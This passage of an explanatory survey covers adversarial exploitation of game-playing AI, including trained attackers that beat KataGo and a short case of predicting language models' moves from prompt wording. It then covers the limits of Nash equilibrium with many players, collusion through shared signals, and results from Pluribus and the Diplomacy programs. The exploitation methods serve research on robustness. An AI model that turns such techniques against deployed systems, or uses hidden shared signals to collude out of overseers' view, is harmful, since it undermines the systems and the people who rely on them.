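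An attacker that adapts to its opponent can also make mistakes. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares language models with a simple adaptive program over 2,000 hands of Leduc poker and in other games. The adaptive program adjusted early to an exploitable opponent. Against a near-equilibrium opponent in Leduc poker, its average winnings per hand were 0.16 lower in the second thousand hands than in the first. The program's model ignored how the opponent's play depended on the opponent's hidden card, so it calculated a best response to a strategy the opponent wasn't using.

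### How much access an attacker needs

A sceptic could object that these attackers had advantages real opponents lack, such as a copy of the target, access to its internal probabilities or unlimited practice games.

The objection is strongest for poker. An opponent at the table can't see how a program would have played each of its 1,326 possible hands, and Johanson and colleagues needed about a million hands to build a useful model of a fixed program. The losses of 3 to 5 big blinds a hand could happen if someone obtained the strategy, for instance by running the program on their own computer, but they aren't an estimate of what an ordinary opponent would win in a match.

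In Go, the attackers needed access to KataGo, which is free to download, to find the flaw but not to use it. The researcher who beat the KataGo program on the public server had no access to that program's network, and other players used the attack successfully against FineArt, whose code isn't public. The trained adversary did much worse against other programs. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman, because it still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Keeping a system secret therefore gives limited protection if a similar one is available for study and the flaw is simple enough for a person to understand.

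Training the loop adversary would take about six years on one graphics processor but about three weeks on a hundred, so the amount of computation is a smaller obstacle than the total suggests. The defences increased the computation needed to win reliably, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

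Attacks on language models may need very few trials. For each version of the prompt, Foster used half of the recorded answers to choose the opponent's reply, 20 answers for each of the three models whose weights are public and five for each of the three commercial ones. Anyone can collect that many answers from the commercial models by buying access. But the attacker may also need to know how the user has worded the prompt. When all the prizes were balanced, Gemma chose the action listed first in all 1,440 of its replies. An attacker who knew the order could predict every move, while one who saw only the moves from a mixture of prompts would see an even split between the two actions.

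## What a Nash equilibrium protects against, and where the protection ends

The poker and Go programs could lose so heavily to their attackers because none of them played an exact equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a strategy guarantees the player at least the value of the game on average. If the game is fair or the players alternate sides, that value averages zero, so the player can't expect to lose. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), call such a strategy unbeatable and point out that the programs that surpassed people at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to find opponents' weaknesses.

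The argument behind this is short. At an equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$, player 2 can't raise its own payoff by switching from $y^*$ to another strategy $y$. In a zero-sum game, a switch that doesn't raise player 2's payoff doesn't lower player 1's, so

$$u(x^*,y)\ \ge\ u(x^*,y^*)=v \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Player 2 is the only other player, so this covers everything that can happen to player 1. To make the same argument about games in general, one would need four premises:

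1. It makes no difference which equilibrium the other players are following.
2. A switch that doesn't help an opponent doesn't hurt the player either.
3. Opponents switch strategies one at a time.
4. The player can find an equilibrium in the first place.

All four hold in a two-player zero-sum game that is small enough to solve. Each can fail when there are more players or when the total payoff varies.

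### Following different equilibria

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and earn something only if they choose the same. Row prefers to meet at A and Column at B:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both playing A is an equilibrium, and so is both playing B. But if Row plays A for the first equilibrium and Column plays B for the second, both get 0. Each could have guaranteed itself an average of 2/3, whatever the other did, without relying on an equilibrium. Row can do this by playing A one third of the time, and Column by playing B one third of the time.

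There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses its own favourite two thirds of the time. Each player then gets 2/3 on average, but the equilibrium mix doesn't guarantee that amount. If Column always plays B, Row gets only 1/3 on average from its equilibrium mix.

This problem can't arise in a two-player zero-sum game. If player 1 takes its strategy from one equilibrium and player 2 from another, player 1 still secures $v$ and player 2 still secures $-v$, so neither can improve and the combination is also an equilibrium. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) tested this on several standard algorithms. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, one algorithm learned a strategy that bluffs 18% of the time and another learned one that bluffs 7% of the time. Both strategies are close to equilibria with the same value. The choice of strategy affected the results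 only against opponents who made mistakes, by less than 0.02 per game.

With three players, the premise can fail even when the payoffs sum to zero. We can add a third player to the game above who makes no decisions and pays the others whatever they win. The payoffs now sum to zero, but Row and Column can still fail to coordinate in the same way.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. At equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to do this. With three players on a clock face, one might aim for the equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and go to 12, another for the one at 1, 5 and 9 and go to 1, and the last for the one at 2, 6 and 10 and go to 2. They end up side by side. The middle player is an hour from each neighbour, and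 could have been five hours from both by standing at 7.

### A bystander who decides the result

In the next game only player 2 has a choice:

| Player 2's choice | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Right | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Player 2 gets 0 either way, so left, right and every mixture of them is an equilibrium. Player 1 has no decisions to make, so it can't make a mistake, but it still loses 2 if player 2 switches from left to right. In a two-player zero-sum game, player 2 would have to gain those 2 points. Here they go to player 3. In a two-player game where the total payoff can vary, they might not go to anyone.

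NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone, is zero at both left and right because no player has an incentive to change strategy. A measure based on players' own incentives therefore can't detect the risk to player 1.

The problem can arise even when player 2 isn't exactly indifferent, as will usually be the case. Suppose player 2 earned an extra 0.01 for choosing left. Left would then be the only equilibrium, and player 1 would appear safe. But player 3 would gain 2 if player 2 chose right, and could pay player 2 far more than 0.01 to do so. A grudge or a small error about the payoffs could also lead player 2 to choose right. Board-game players call this kingmaking, where someone who can no longer win decides which of the others will.

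### Opponents who act together

The definition of equilibrium considers only one player switching at a time. To see how much this leaves out, suppose three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. For the third player, the payoffs are:

| The other two show | Third player shows heads | Third player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
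| Both heads | 0 | −2 |
| Both tails | −2 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 |

If everyone flips a fair coin, each player averages 0. The third player loses 2 when he is the odd one out, which happens a quarter of the time, and gains 1 when one of the others is, which happens half the time. This is an equilibrium, and it also protects the third player against any change by just one of the others, since his average stays at 0.

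Now suppose the other two players secretly flip one coin each round and both show the result, so neither is ever the odd one out. Whatever the third player does, it fails to match them half the time and loses an average of 1 a round, while they gain 0.5 each. Learning doesn't help, because the coin flips have no pattern. A no-regret learner in the third player's position would lose 1 a round and still have no regret, since always showing heads or always showing tails would have lost just as much.

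The partners need the shared coin to do this. If each mixes independently, the best they can do is hold the third player to 0. Let $a$ measure how far one partner leans towards heads, from −1 for always tails through 0 for an even mix to 1 for always heads, and let $b$ do the same for the other. A third player who flips a fair coin averages $-ab$, so the partners hurt it only if they lean the same way. But the third player can then lean that way too. Its better option pays

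$$\frac{|a+b|}{2}-ab,$$

which is never negative, because when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, $|a+b|/2$ is at least $\sqrt{ab}$, and $\sqrt{ab}$ is at least $ab$. For example, if both partners show heads 75% of the time, the third player can always show heads and earn 0.25 a round.

So the minimax theorem fails here. If the third player commits to a mix first, the partners can both show the side it is less likely to show, and the best it can secure is −1, by mixing evenly. If the partners commit first to independent mixes, it gets at least 0. Writing $z$ for the third player's mix,

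$$\max_z \min_{a,b} u_3 = -1 \;<\; 0 = \min_{a,b} \max_z u_3.$$

With two players these numbers would be equal. A shared coin also makes them equal, at −1, because it lets the partners act as a single player.

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studied such games from the side of a team whose members share a payoff and face a single adversary. The members may talk before the game but can't correlate their actions during it (Iimura, 2024, *On the team-maxmin equilibria*). A team can lose a lot by not being able to correlate. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) gives a game in which two teammates win 1 if their coins and the adversary's all match. They can guarantee only 1/4 by randomizing independently, but 1/2 with a shared coin.

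Opponents can therefore act together even if they cannot talk. Farina notes that they only need a common signal. For instance, two programs could feed the current time into the same random number generator and get the same "coin flip" without exchanging a message. If teammates can also communicate freely and privately during the game, they count as one player. Brown and Sandholm, for example, class Dota 2, a video game with two teams of five, as a two-player zero-sum game because teammates have the same aim and can share everything they know.

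### Finding an equilibrium

The proof that every finite game has an equilibrium doesn't provide a fast way to find one. For two-player zero-sum games, there are algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game. For other games, the problem is PPAD-hard, as Ganzfried notes.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. One such problem involves an enormous network of points connected by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow leading into each point and at most one leading out. You start at a point with an arrow out and none in, and your task is to find an end of a path. The path from your starting point can't branch or return to an earlier point, so it has to end somewhere. A simple rule gives you the neighbours of any point, but you never see the whole network, and the path may be too long to follow in practice. A problem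 is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

Finding a Nash equilibrium doesn't get easier with more players, even if payoffs sum to zero. Brown and Sandholm add a dummy player to turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum one. Anyone who could quickly solve all three-player zero-sum games could therefore quickly solve all two-player games in which the total payoff varies. Approximate equilibria are also hard to find in general.

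These statements describe the worst case as games grow, so a particular game may be easy. But even small games can be hard. Ganzfried tests algorithms on three-player Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card and there is one round of betting. With four cards in the deck, each player has 16 situations to plan for, and the best exact method solves the game in 1.1 seconds. With five cards there are 20 situations, and the same method had not finished after eight hours. Ganzfried knows of no exact algorithm that can solve the five-card game.

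Approximation works much better here. Ganzfried's method repeatedly adjusts all the strategies to reduce NashConv. It does best after a warm-up of 1,000 rounds of fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the others' average past play. It then finds strategies from which no player can gain even 0.0001 by deviating alone. The method isn't guaranteed to work in other games, and it can't handle three-player Leduc poker directly because the description of the strategies it needs to store would not fit in memory.

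Some classes of game are also easier than the general case. In games between a team and one adversary, an exact equilibrium is still hard to find, but an efficient algorithm can get as close to one as desired. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals build on this result in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*.

### Six-player poker without a guarantee

Despite these problems, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm did not claim that it played an equilibrium, and judged it by whether it consistently beat strong human players. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) explains that Pluribus dispenses with theoretical guarantees because an equilibrium strategy can lose when there are more than two players.

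Pluribus learned a strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself with a method called counterfactual regret minimization. The program simulates a hand, then goes back over one player's decisions and works out how much more or less each alternative would have earned. It adds these differences to running totals and chooses actions with higher totals more often. As with other no-regret methods, the average strategy may not approach an equilibrium in a game with six players. Like the programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, Pluribus learned on a simplified version of the game, considering between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision. Training took eight days on one server and would have cost about \$144 at the cloud prices of the time.

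After the first round of betting, Pluribus searches for a better strategy than the blueprint. It looks only a few moves ahead, so it has to make an assumption about how play continues after that. If it assumed that everyone would follow one fixed strategy, it could choose something as easy to exploit as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, which looks harmless only while the opponent mixes evenly. Pluribus therefore assumes that each player can choose among four strategies for continuing: the blueprint, and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. It also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold before acting on the one it has, so that its bets reveal less about its hand. Unusual bet sizes, which one of Lisý and Bowling's programs handled badly, usually trigger a new search.

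In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than \$1 million at poker. After a statistical correction for luck, it won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. This is a very high win rate against strong opponents, but the evidence that Pluribus had an edge is not overwhelming, because the 95% confidence interval, roughly −0.001 to 0.097, includes zero.

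In another experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. They lost an average of 0.032 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.015. Facebook AI (2019) later added a third professional, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker. He lost 0.005 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.010, so his result is indistinguishable from breaking even.

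The definition of equilibrium covers only the experiment in which one person played against five copies of Pluribus. If Pluribus played an exact equilibrium, that person could not have won in expectation. Pluribus also won when one copy played against five people, although game theory gives no guarantee in that case.

Neither experiment tested whether opponents could gain by acting together. Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents and has no information about who they are, so its copies could not deliberately collude. Secret partnerships among the professionals were unlikely because they played under aliases, weren't told who else was taking part, and competed with each other for shares of \$50,000. Two players who shared information about their cards would have been a harder test.

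Brown and Sandholm take Pluribus's steady results over the 12 days as a sign that the professionals found no weaknesses in its fixed strategy. That is only modest evidence, since 10,000 hands are far fewer than Johanson and colleagues needed to model a much simpler program. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play poker for money, so other researchers couldn't train an attacker against Pluribus as they did against KataGo.

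Poker may also be an unusually favourable case. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues observe in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) that poker's rules forbid collusion and that players often fold until only two remain. Much of a six-player game is then close to a two-player zero-sum game. Facebook AI also cautioned that the approach might not work in every setting with several players, and that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple coordination games.

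### Diplomacy and the habits of human players

Diplomacy is a board game that depends on the kind of cooperation that poker forbids. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and write down their orders at the same time. All units are equally strong, so a player often needs support from someone else's unit to advance, and the supporting order has to match the move exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

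In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, by self-play without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, scoring 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. But an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of games, which shows that its strategy was far from an exact equilibrium.

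In the seven-player game, DORA's results depended on which programs it played against. The researchers placed one program among six copies of another and measured the single program's share of the points, which would be 14.3% if all were equally good. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The "human-based" program started with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play, but considered only moves that the original human-trained network suggested.

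| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-based program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-based program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-based program | 2.2% |

DORA is not simply a weak player, since SearchBot also did badly among six copies of it. DORA's low score among the SearchBots suggests a clash of conventions, like the one between the players choosing A and B above. When two players could profitably attack a third, it may not matter much which of them moves and which supports, but they have to agree. DORA's copies agree with each other because they learned together, while separately trained versions seem to have settled on different habits. DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker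 program that imitates human play, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that in cooperative games even unlimited self-play doesn't ensure good results with people, because people use only a few of the many possible conventions. For instance, a program that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not invent English. They also describe an earlier Diplomacy program that, as it trained, did better in games with self-play programs but worse in games with programs that imitate people.

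Their own program, Diplodocus, uses human games to stay close to human conventions. During self-play, each player $i$ maximizes

$$u_i-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is its strategy, $\tau_i$ is a strategy that imitates people, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. A large $\lambda$ keeps the player close to human habits, and a small one lets it pursue points more freely. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of values of $\lambda$, but uses a small one itself. It therefore plays something close to a best response to people, instead of its part in an equilibrium.

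The researchers tested two versions of the program in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. Brown, Dinan and colleagues then introduced Cicero, a program that plays the full game, including negotiation. According to Meta AI, Cicero played 40 games against 82 anonymous people and scored more than twice their average.

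Because people in these tournaments didn't know which player was the program, they couldn't easily gang up on it or study its habits. The results therefore show how well the programs play with people who treat them as ordinary opponents, but not how they would do against people trying to exploit them. Anthony and colleagues looked for ways to exploit their own Diplomacy programs. Training reduced the exploitability they measured, but the programs remained fairly exploitable.

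### Whether equilibrium is still worth computing

Brown and Sandholm conclude from Pluribus that self-play combined with search can produce superhuman strategies in some large games with many players, even without a known guarantee. They question whether any solution concept from game theory is the right target in such games. Ganzfried still treats Nash equilibrium as the central solution concept and works on computing it more accurately. In his five-card tests, counterfactual regret minimization came close to an equilibrium within a few hundred rounds and then moved significantly further away. A program trained this way might therefore be further from equilibrium than its developers could tell from its match results.

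A good match record is evidence about how a player will do against opponents like those in the match. In a nearly exact equilibrium, no player can gain much by deviating alone while everyone else keeps to that equilibrium, but this doesn't limit how much a deviation might harm the others. Computing an equilibrium can still be useful, for instance to find actions that a lone opponent could easily punish. For a guarantee against every opponent, a player has to rely on its security level or on weaker guarantees about regret. In the game of heads and tails above, the third player's equilibrium payoff is 0, but its security level is −1.

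## What can still be guaranteed with many players and variable payoffs

A player can guarantee itself at least its security level in any game, however many players there are and however closely the others cooperate. To find this level, the player treats everyone else as a single opponent trying to minimize its payoff. This turns the game into a two-player zero-sum game, which the player can solve knowing only its own payoffs. The calculation can be very large. With ten players and ten actions each, every player has ten billion payoffs.

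The guaranteed payoff is often low because it must hold whatever the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a player can guarantee only 1 per round, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3.

A no-regret learner gets at least its security level in the long run without computing it. Its average payoff nearly matches that of the best fixed action against the moves the others actually made, and that action does at least as well as the mixed strategy that guarantees the security level. If the others aren't trying to hurt the learner, the best fixed action may earn far more than the security level. The guarantee holds even if the others collude or know the algorithm. But, as in the extortion example, it doesn't cover what the learner loses by provoking the others.

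### What average play approaches

If every player uses a no-regret algorithm, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Average play here means the probability distribution given by how often each combination of actions occurred. A player's regret per round is what it would gain, on average over this distribution, by switching to its best fixed action, so as everyone's regret per round goes to zero, so does any gain from switching. The same reasoning with swap regret gives the set of correlated equilibria, and both results hold for any finite game with any number of players. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that algorithms can also compute both kinds of equilibrium in polynomial time.

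But play approaches a set of equilibria, some of which may be bad for a particular player. In the earlier game where Row prefers to meet at A and Column at B, Row's payoff in a correlated equilibrium can be anything from 2/3 to 2. Row's security level is 2/3, so the result about average play guarantees Row no more than Row could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

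The equilibrium also describes the players' joint behavior, and their strategies may not form an equilibrium once the players are separated. MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, points out that learners can coordinate through their shared history, which new opponents don't have. Suppose Row and Column have learned to meet at A in half the rounds and at B in the other half, for an average of 1.5 each. If each now plays a stranger and both players in each pair choose A or B at random, they meet only half the time and average 0.75. Row would earn 1 by always playing A against the stranger, so the separate strategies aren't an equilibrium.

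### Why play may never settle

Three players sit in a ring, and each shows heads (H) or tails (T). A player scores 1 if their coin differs from the next player's, and 0 otherwise. The three coins can't all differ from each other, so at least one player always scores 0. Suppose they start at HTH, and in each round the one player who scored 0 switches. Play then goes from HTH to HTT, HHT, THT, THH, TTH and back to HTH, and this cycle repeats forever.

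Each player scores 1 in four of the six rounds, an average of 2/3. Averaged over time, this cycle is a correlated equilibrium, because whichever side a player shows, its neighbour shows the other side two thirds of the time. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone flips a fair coin and averages 1/2, so players can benefit from failing to settle.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) uses this game to show that the problem is general. A learning process is uncoupled if no player's adjustments depend on the other players' payoffs. Most practical learning rules are uncoupled, because players rarely know each other's payoffs. The paper proves that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled process, in which players respond to each other's current mixes, is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

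To see why, suppose player 3 scores 1.1 instead of 1 when it shows heads against player 1's tails. Player 3 is then indifferent only if player 1 shows heads 52.4% of the time, so this becomes player 1's equilibrium frequency. Now let player 1 show heads 52.4% of the time while the others mix evenly. If player 3 does get the extra 0.1, this is the equilibrium and player 1 must stay there. Otherwise, player 1 should move back towards 50%. But player 1's rule doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 stays in both cases.

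The same argument applies to the other two players, so no player corrects its own deviations from an even mix. Near the equilibrium, small deviations grow or shrink at different rates in different directions, and these rates add up to the sum of the players' self-corrections, which is zero. A stable equilibrium would require deviations to shrink in every direction, which is impossible when the rates add up to zero.

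This result does not cover every case. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own, and some uncoupled processes reach equilibrium. Another paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in which no one randomizes, if the game has one, which the ring game does not.

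Knowing everyone's payoffs doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) gives games in which no continuous learning process converges to the Nash equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) that the proof relies on a strict definition of convergence and a game with special numerical coincidences in its payoffs. Otherwise, players could pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, though they would have to know where it is before taking the first step. Biggar and his co-authors conjecture that if some process always converged and each step were easy to compute, there would also be a fast way to compute equilibria. Nobody has proved this, partly because such a process could still take exponentially many steps.

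How often play fails to settle depends on the game and the learning rule. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied learning in games with random payoffs and found cycles and chaos as well as convergence. When players have many possible actions, the range of settings for which learning converges to a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. For games with many more players than actions, however, *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) describes a simple process that reaches an equilibrium in unmixed actions in nearly all games that have one. Real games don't have random payoffs, so we can't use either result to predict how often play would settle in, say, an advertising market.

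### An equal share in symmetric games

Some types of game allow stronger guarantees. Poker, mahjong and Diplomacy all have a fixed total payoff and become symmetric if the players draw their seats at random. A natural minimum to aim for in such games is an equal share, which is $C/n$ for $n$ players and a total of $C$. Ge and colleagues worked out when a player can secure this share, setting the total to zero so that an equal share is an average payoff of 0.

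If all the opponents use the same mixed strategy, a player can copy it, and by symmetry everyone then averages 0. The best response to that strategy does at least as well. A player who can learn the opponents' common strategy can therefore secure an equal share, as long as it doesn't change too quickly.

Neither condition is enough without the other. The paper's majority-vote game is the odd-one-out game from the previous section at half the stakes, with the options 0 and 1. Two opponents who always make the same choice as each other, but adapt it to a player's mix, can make that player lose at least 1/2 a round. If the payoffs are reversed, the odd one out gains 1 and the others lose 1/2 each. When one opponent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1 in this reversed game, the third player is always in the majority and loses 1/2 every round. These opponents never adapt and don't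 need to coordinate, but they use different strategies.

A website that matches players at random from a large pool can come close to meeting these conditions. Suppose the pool has $N$ people and payoffs in an $n$-player game lie between −1 and 1. A player's average payoff against $n-1$ people from the pool differs by at most $2(n-2)^2/N$ from the average payoff against opponents who all use the pool's average strategy. For four-player mahjong with a pool of 10,000, that is 0.0008 per game. A large pool is also unlikely to adapt quickly to one player. The argument fails if friends arrange to sit at the same table.

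Against opponents whose common strategy is fixed, multiplicative weights guarantees an equal share up to an error of order $1/\sqrt T$. If the opponents adapt, the guarantees depend on $V$, the total amount by which the learner's payoffs change over $T$ rounds. Algorithms that try to match the best action in each round fall short of that action's payoff by order $(V/T)^{1/3}$ a round, ignoring logarithmic factors. Copying one opponent's previous action is much simpler and falls short of an equal share by at most $(V+1)/T$ a round on average. With $V=100$ and $T=10{,}000$, this bound is about 0.01, while $(V/T)^{1/3}$ is about 0.2. Copying gives a tighter guarantee of an equal share but has little chance of earning more.

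Self-play from scratch, the method behind Pluribus, can't provide this guarantee because it ignores how the real opponents play. In the majority-vote game, it may settle on either option, and the opponents may have settled on the other.

Ge and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method on two games. They also tested self-play that starts from an imitation of the opponents, with and without a Diplodocus-style penalty for moving away from that imitation. In the majority-vote game, the opponents chose 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.51, so the best response was always to choose 1. The other game had 30 players and three actions. If more than 20% of the players choose A, B beats A and both beat C. Otherwise, C beats B and both beat A. The opponents chose A 39.9% of the time, B 60% and C 0.1%.

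| Training method | Majority vote: runs that settled on the losing option | 30-player game: average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch | 52% | −12.67 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 48% | −12.67 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a penalty | 42% to 50% | −12.67 |
| Multiplicative weights against the real opponents | 0% | 1.00 |

In the 30-player game, all versions of self-play ended up choosing C. Everyone choosing C is an equilibrium, but C is the worst possible choice against these opponents. Even when self-play started from a perfect copy of the opponents' strategy, it moved away from it.

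The researchers designed these games to make self-play fail, and their versions of the methods left out features such as Pluribus's search during play. The results therefore show that the general approach can fail, but not that any particular system does. In the majority-vote game, the wrong choice lowered a player's payoff by only about 0.01 a round. The strategies that multiplicative weights learned are also no safer against opponents who adapt. For example, a player who always chooses 1 in the majority-vote game loses 1 a round if both opponents switch to 0.

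### Games that nearly split into pairs

In a University of Alberta thesis, MacQueen instead looks for games in which strategies learned through self-play are safe against new opponents. Suppose three shops compete in pairs, each pair in its own town, and each shop's profit is the sum of its profits in its two towns. Games that split into two-player games like this are called polymatrix games. Each player must use the same strategy in all of its two-player games.

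If the total payoff is also fixed, the average strategies from no-regret self-play approach a Nash equilibrium, even when each player plays its own average strategy independently. But playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't by itself protect a player. In one of MacQueen's examples, player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or each other. If player 0 relaxes, each player who attacks it takes 1 from it. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel out. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes, the other two attack each other, and everyone gets 0. Player 1 gains nothing by switching to attack player 0 alone, because it would take 1 from player 0 and lose 1 to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both switch, player 0 loses 2.

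The equilibrium fails to protect player 0 because it isn't an equilibrium of the separate pairwise games. In the game between players 0 and 1 alone, player 1 has a reason to attack. MacQueen therefore adds a condition he calls subgame stability, which requires that neither player in any pairwise game can gain more than a small amount $\gamma$ by changing strategy. Each pairwise game is constant-sum, so each opponent can then reduce the player's payoff by at most $\gamma$. Coordination doesn't help the opponents, because each one does its damage separately.

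Few real games split up exactly. If all payoffs are within $\delta$ of those in a suitable polymatrix game, a player's loss against new opponents, compared with its payoff in self-play, is at most

$$(n-1)\gamma+2\delta.$$

Three-player Kuhn poker doesn't fit well as a whole. MacQueen found a few strategies for which $\delta$ must be at least 0.125 chips, so the bound can't be lower than 0.25 chips a hand. The game may fit better when restricted to the strategies that players actually learn. MacQueen generated 900 sets of strategies by self-play with counterfactual regret minimization, from different random starting points, and divided them into 30 groups. Within these groups, $\delta$ was at most 0.0044 and $\gamma$ at most 0.00025, which limits the loss to less than 0.01 chips a hand. In three-player Leduc poker, the same analysis gave an average limit of 0.026 chips, and the actual worst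 losses were about 40% of the limit.

These results help explain why self-play works so well in poker with several players. But they show small losses only against opponents who learned the same way, and an opponent looking for weaknesses could play outside that part of the game.

Self-play did much worse in a cooperative game, even when every player had been trained by self-play. One player sees which of two hands the dealer has chosen and sends one of two signals to two partners, who must each name the hand. All three get 1 if both partners are right and 0 otherwise. The players learned a code in every training run, but the codes from some runs were the opposite of those from others, so the payoff could fall from 1 to 0 when MacQueen mixed players from different runs. The best polymatrix approximation had $\delta=0.5$ and $\gamma$ close to zero, so the formula correctly predicted a possible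 loss of 1.

### Counting deviations by groups

In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed the strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can change strategy together so that every member of the group gains. Many games have no such equilibrium, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each player there does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both can gain by switching to cooperation together.

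Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, instead look for the joint strategy that leaves groups the least to gain. For a distribution $\pi$ over joint actions, they define coalition exploitability as

$$\max_{S,\ \hat a_S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[u_i(\hat a_S,a_{-S})-u_i(a)\right],$$

where $S$ is a group, $\hat a_S$ is what its members do instead, and $a_{-S}$ is what everyone else does. This is the largest average gain per member that any group can achieve. A minimum average-strong equilibrium is a distribution that makes it as small as possible, and every finite game has one.

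In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0.

| Joint strategy | Total payoff | Most a player can gain alone | Most the pair can gain, per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both cooperate | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A coin decides which one defects | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

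The third option is the minimum average-strong equilibrium. It requires a shared coin, and the player whose turn it is to cooperate has to accept a payoff of 0 when defecting would give it 0.2.

In other games, even the best joint strategy leaves groups with a lot to gain. In the odd-one-out game, coalition exploitability cannot go below 0.5, the amount each partner gains when two players secretly share a coin. The measure also ignores how a group's change of strategy affects everyone else, so a low value doesn't limit a player's losses. Finally, it averages the gains within a group, which assumes that members who gain can compensate those who lose.

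Finding such an equilibrium is straightforward in a small game, where a linear program can include every joint action, but becomes NP-hard in games with many players. The running time depends on how the players are connected. Liu and colleagues draw a network that links two players whenever both of their actions affect the same player's payoff, and use its treewidth, $w$, to measure how far it is from a tree. Their algorithm's running time grows roughly as $A^{w+1}$, where $A$ is the number of actions per player. With ten actions, this factor is 1,000 for a treewidth of 2, but $10^{20}$ for 20 players who all affect each other. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth.

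In experiments on random games, the coalition exploitability of ordinary learning algorithms was well above the minimum, and in games that split into pairs it increased with the size of the game. But some coarse correlated equilibria in these games came close to the minimum. If the players had reached one of them, they could have had most of the available protection against groups without giving up protection against individuals.

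Liu and colleagues also study how much a group can raise its total payoff by tolerating some incentive for players to deviate alone. They prove that each equal increase in tolerance raises the highest possible total by no more than the previous increase did. In their prisoner's dilemma, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.1 increases the highest possible total from 0.4 to 1.0. Reaching the maximum of 1.2 requires a tolerance of 0.4.

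## Several learners facing one strategic opponent

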